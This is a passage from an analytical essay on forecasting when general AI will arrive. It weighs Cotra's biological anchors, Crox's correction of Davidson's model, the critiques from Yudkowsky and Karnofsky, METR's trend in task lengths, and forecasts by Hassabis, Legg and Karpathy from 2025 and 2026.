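Crox's corrected version of Davidson's model predicts full automation in about 2030. Alexander attributes this date to better growth figures, but Crox also lowered the computation required. He guessed that the AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research, and extrapolated from this that AI that can do everything would require 2 × 10³² FLOP, instead of Davidson's 10³⁶. In the version of the model Crox used, faster growth alone moved full automation from 2040 to 2034, the lower requirement alone moved it to 2032, and the two together moved it to 2028. The 2030 date is his average across faster and slower scenarios.

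Much of the correction therefore came from looking at what AI systems could already do, rather than from better biological estimates. The result also calls for caution, because Crox's fastest scenario, in which AI could do every task by the end of 2026, now looks wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 still does worse than professionals on most freelance projects.

It is also too early to say that Cotra's forecast failed. General AI hasn't arrived, so Alexander compares her date with what informed people now expect. If it arrives in 2030, which she gave nearly a 10 percent chance, that would count against her model but wouldn't refute it.

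### One bad number or a bad method?

Alexander thinks the method was mostly sound. Cotra correctly expected progress to come from larger training runs and effective compute to be a useful measure. He attributes the forecast's error mainly to one badly estimated input, along with a few smaller errors in the same direction. He agrees with Hobbhahn that Cotra should have treated quantities such as algorithmic progress as ranges instead of single values. The model would then have given more weight to early dates, and a formal check might have shown how much the result depended on that input.

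Yudkowsky thinks the method was wrong. He argues that the date depends on how much computation general AI requires at each level of knowledge, which we can't learn from biology. He expected engineers to reach general AI by a route that Cotra's calculation didn't describe, especially if it took until 2040. He also cites "Platt's law", a half-serious rule that people always predict AI will arrive in about 30 years. Cotra's 2020 report fits this rule, with a median of about 2050.

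A reply to Alexander on the forum LessWrong sides with Yudkowsky and compares Cotra's model to a quick estimate of the number of car dealerships in the United States. Multiplying five guesses usually gives an answer within a factor of five, because the errors partly cancel, but only if you understand each quantity well enough that your guess is typically off by just a factor of two. On this view, the nematodes in the evolution anchor are a warning sign, because a method that leads to counting worms may contain less visible mistakes elsewhere.

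The reply also disputes that progress came mainly from scale. Earlier GPT generations each used roughly 100 times as much training computation as the one before, but GPT-5 used only two or three times as much as GPT-4. Many of the gains came from letting models reason at length before answering, which Cotra hadn't included. Alexander regards this as a small departure from a long trend. Some readers of the reply agreed, because long reasoning soon becomes expensive and can't replace larger training runs indefinitely.

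The record doesn't clearly favor Yudkowsky's method either. In 1999, aged 19, he gave 2020 as the most realistic date for a self-improving AI that would surpass humanity. In 2021 he suspected that scaling up GPT-3's exact design would stop bringing useful gains at about the level people then expected of GPT-4. Developers have since gone far beyond that level with descendants of the same architecture, although they also changed the training methods. His expectation that AI would arrive well before 2050 looks better than Cotra's median, but a more accurate date wouldn't show that his reasoning was right.

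I think the two sides are judging different parts of the model. Alexander has good evidence that counting effective compute was useful, but much weaker evidence that the brain or evolution shows how much effective compute general AI requires, because that can be tested only when somebody builds general AI.

### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky's simplest argument against the biological part is an analogy with energy. Nobody would predict that general AI will arrive once a machine can draw the brain's 20 watts, which machines could do before electronic computers existed. He sees no better reason to expect it when a machine matches the brain's computation, or when a training run matches evolution's, because brains and AI systems use computation as differently as they use energy. He thinks comparing their computation seems less absurd only because we know so little about how either would use it.

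This objection works well against Moravec, who expected the same amount of computing to give about the same result. Cotra can partly answer it, because more training computation has regularly produced better AI models. Making more electricity available doesn't do that by itself, so forecasters have a reason to count FLOP that doesn't apply to watts.

But that reason comes from experiments on AI, which show that more computation helps but not how much is enough. Cotra took that amount from biology, and Yudkowsky's objection still applies to it. A brain can run on 20 watts, but we can infer little from that about how much power a chip will use. Similarly, the fact that 10⁴¹ FLOP was enough for natural selection doesn't make it a likely figure for gradient descent.

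### Bounds instead of dates

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy when Cotra wrote her report there, accepts much of this criticism in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He thinks developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI in the way her model assumes, but he values the model because it shows which dates would be surprising. It implies that by 2060 developers will be able to afford some absurdly large training runs and will have had 40 years to find better methods, so he would be mildly surprised if nobody had built transformative AI by then.

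He turned these judgments into probabilities, along with the range he thought a reasonable person could defend:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's estimate | Range he could sympathize with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* says that Yudkowsky mostly attacks assumptions Cotra didn't make. She had written that once one route to transformative AI is affordable, somebody may take that route or any cheaper one. A new method would make AI arrive earlier, so the chance of finding one doesn't weaken an upper limit on the arrival date. Yudkowsky answers that the limit holds only if the expensive route works at all. Nobody knows yet whether it does for brain-sized neural networks.

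Karnofsky also defends Moravec. He calls a date of 2010 to 2020 impressive for someone writing in 1988, when most people thought human-level AI was nowhere near. But he judges that date against his own expectation of about 2060, and Moravec's forecast will look much worse if general AI turns out to be a century away. On Platt's law, he notes that past forecasts fit it only loosely, that his own median was 40 years away, and that other readers of the same report had medians under 15 years.

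The weak part of Karnofsky's position is the upper end of his range for the probability of AI by 2036. He had little sympathy for anyone who put it above 50 percent, as many well-informed people now do. Nothing in evolution's record ruled this out. An upper limit on the computation required is evidence against a very late date but not against an early one, because the true requirement may be far below the limit. Karnofsky acknowledged this in his reply, saying that Cotra's report gives no reason to change your mind if you expect AI soon on other grounds.

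### When would evolution's total be affordable?

We can try to turn the evolution anchor into a latest date. GPT-5, released in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Reaching 10⁴¹ takes an increase of 2 × 10¹⁵, and the time this needs is

log(2 × 10¹⁵) / log(yearly growth).

At 10.7-fold growth a year, this would take about 15 years, until about 2040. At 3.6-fold, it would take a little over 27 years, until the early 2050s.

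These dates barely depend on the starting point. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected ten models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026, so 5 × 10²⁵ is a low starting point. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ brings the dates forward by one year at the faster rate and nearly two at the slower. The target matters somewhat more. Alexander's 2026 post puts evolution's total compute at 10⁴⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's figure, which would add four years at the faster rate or seven at the slower.

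The main problem is that neither growth rate can last that long. Suppose the run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP cost $100 million, and a dollar buys 35 percent more computation each year. After 27 years, a dollar would buy about 3,300 times as much. Higher spending would have to supply the rest of the increase, so the final run would cost about 6 × 10¹⁹ dollars, roughly half a million times what the world produces in a year.

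Limits will appear much sooner than that. Crox expects electricity to become a serious constraint at about 10²⁹ FLOP, and chips and data at around 10³⁰. With 3.6-fold growth a year, a company that starts from Grok 4 would reach 10²⁹ in 2029. Growth could speed up for a time if AI takes over the research that improves chips and algorithms, as Davidson's model allows, but it would still require power stations and chip factories.

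Another problem with the faster rate is that it includes better algorithms. Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation it takes to train a neural network to a given standard, and it has come from better architectures, better data and better ways of using gradient descent. None of these helps a program that makes random changes to simulated animals and keeps the survivors, so the relevant rate for a rerun of evolution is the 3.6-fold growth in physical computation alone.

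Researchers have improved evolutionary search too, but AlphaEvolve does better than blind mutation by using what a language model has learned. Natural selection worked without such knowledge, so we can't infer from its success that a search like AlphaEvolve's would produce general AI.

Even if the faster rate applied, 15 years of algorithmic progress would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 14 million, and the training run would still need 7 × 10³³ physical FLOP. That is 350,000 times as much as the largest run forecasters project for 2028.

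Developers may never be able to afford 10⁴¹ FLOP, and the estimate doesn't guarantee general AI by 2040 or 2053. Karnofsky relied on Cotra's projection that they could afford it by 2100. When Alexander tried less generous assumptions about money and economic growth in his 2022 essay, the evolution anchor suggested that AI probably wouldn't arrive this century. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky calls this anchor very conservative because machine learning progresses much faster than natural selection. That is a good reason to expect AI before anyone can afford to repeat evolution, but it is based on the success of machine learning rather than on biology.

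### What evolution adds when we can watch AI

In 1988, forecasters had little evidence besides brains and graphs of computer speed, but they can now measure AI directly. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, records how long software tasks take people and finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. From 2019 to 2025, this length doubled about every seven months. Alexander wrote in early 2026 that it was approaching a full day. If the trend continued from eight hours, the length would reach a month of work, about 167 hours, 31 months later, in the second half of 2028.

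This calculation has its own weaknesses. Success half the time isn't enough for most jobs, and software is easier to check than most work. The trend has also depended on rapid growth in computation, so it may slow when that growth does. But unlike the evolution anchor, the calculation can be tested within months against each new model.

Evidence from evolution and evidence from current models are useful for forecasting different dates. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance that current methods will lead to general AI by 2050. To judge whether 2029 or 2039 is more likely, she needs to know how fast models are improving and what they still can't do. Evidence from evolution can't help her choose, because evolution's total computation is 100 trillion times that of today's largest training runs.

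Evolution's example can help with the other 30 percent, in which current methods stall. Without it, she might give even odds that people would find another method by 2100. Evolution shows that at least one process without any understanding produced human intelligence, so she might raise this to 70 percent. Her overall probability for 2100 then rises from 85 to 91 percent, while her forecast for 2030 does not change.

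The increase is modest because progress in AI has already removed many doubts about what machines can do. Nobody needs the example of the brain to believe that a machine can prove a hard theorem. The example is more useful for abilities that AI still lacks. People learn a language from a tiny fraction of the words a model is trained on. Those who think this ability is essential therefore have good reason to believe that a physical system can have it, but they still don't know when engineers will work out how to build one.

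A war or an international ban on the largest training runs could also delay general AI, no matter how easily intelligence evolves. Chalmers would count either one as a defeater.

### Forecasts from autumn 2026

The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) reports that Hassabis expects general AI, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. He has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could arrive at general relativity. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with him, uses a lower standard, "Minimal AGI", which means a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. According to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026), he puts the chance of reaching it before 2028 at over 50 percent, with 65 percent as a provisional figure. Both men could be right even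 if a system that meets Legg's standard fails Hassabis's test for several more years.

Hassabis says he is "updating nearer and nearer", as one would expect from someone responding to new results. Legg was already predicting human-level AI for around 2028 on his blog in 2011, and he told Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he had formed this view in about 2001, after reading Kurzweil on the growth of computing power. So one of today's prominent forecasts began with the kind of reasoning that led Moravec to predict 2010. If Legg is right, his forecast will be a success for extrapolating computing power, but it is only one of many such forecasts.

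Both work at Google DeepMind and see models before the public does, which is a reason to take them seriously. But their company benefits when people believe its products will soon become far more capable.

In October 2025, Karpathy estimated on different grounds that general AI was still a decade away. He listed what AI systems couldn't yet do, such as keep learning after training, and judged from long experience how much time such problems usually take to solve. He and Hassabis could agree on every measurement of current models and still disagree about how hard the remaining problems are. Knowing how much computation evolution used wouldn't settle that disagreement. Legg's forecast will be the first that can be clearly tested, since 2028 begins in less than 13 months.
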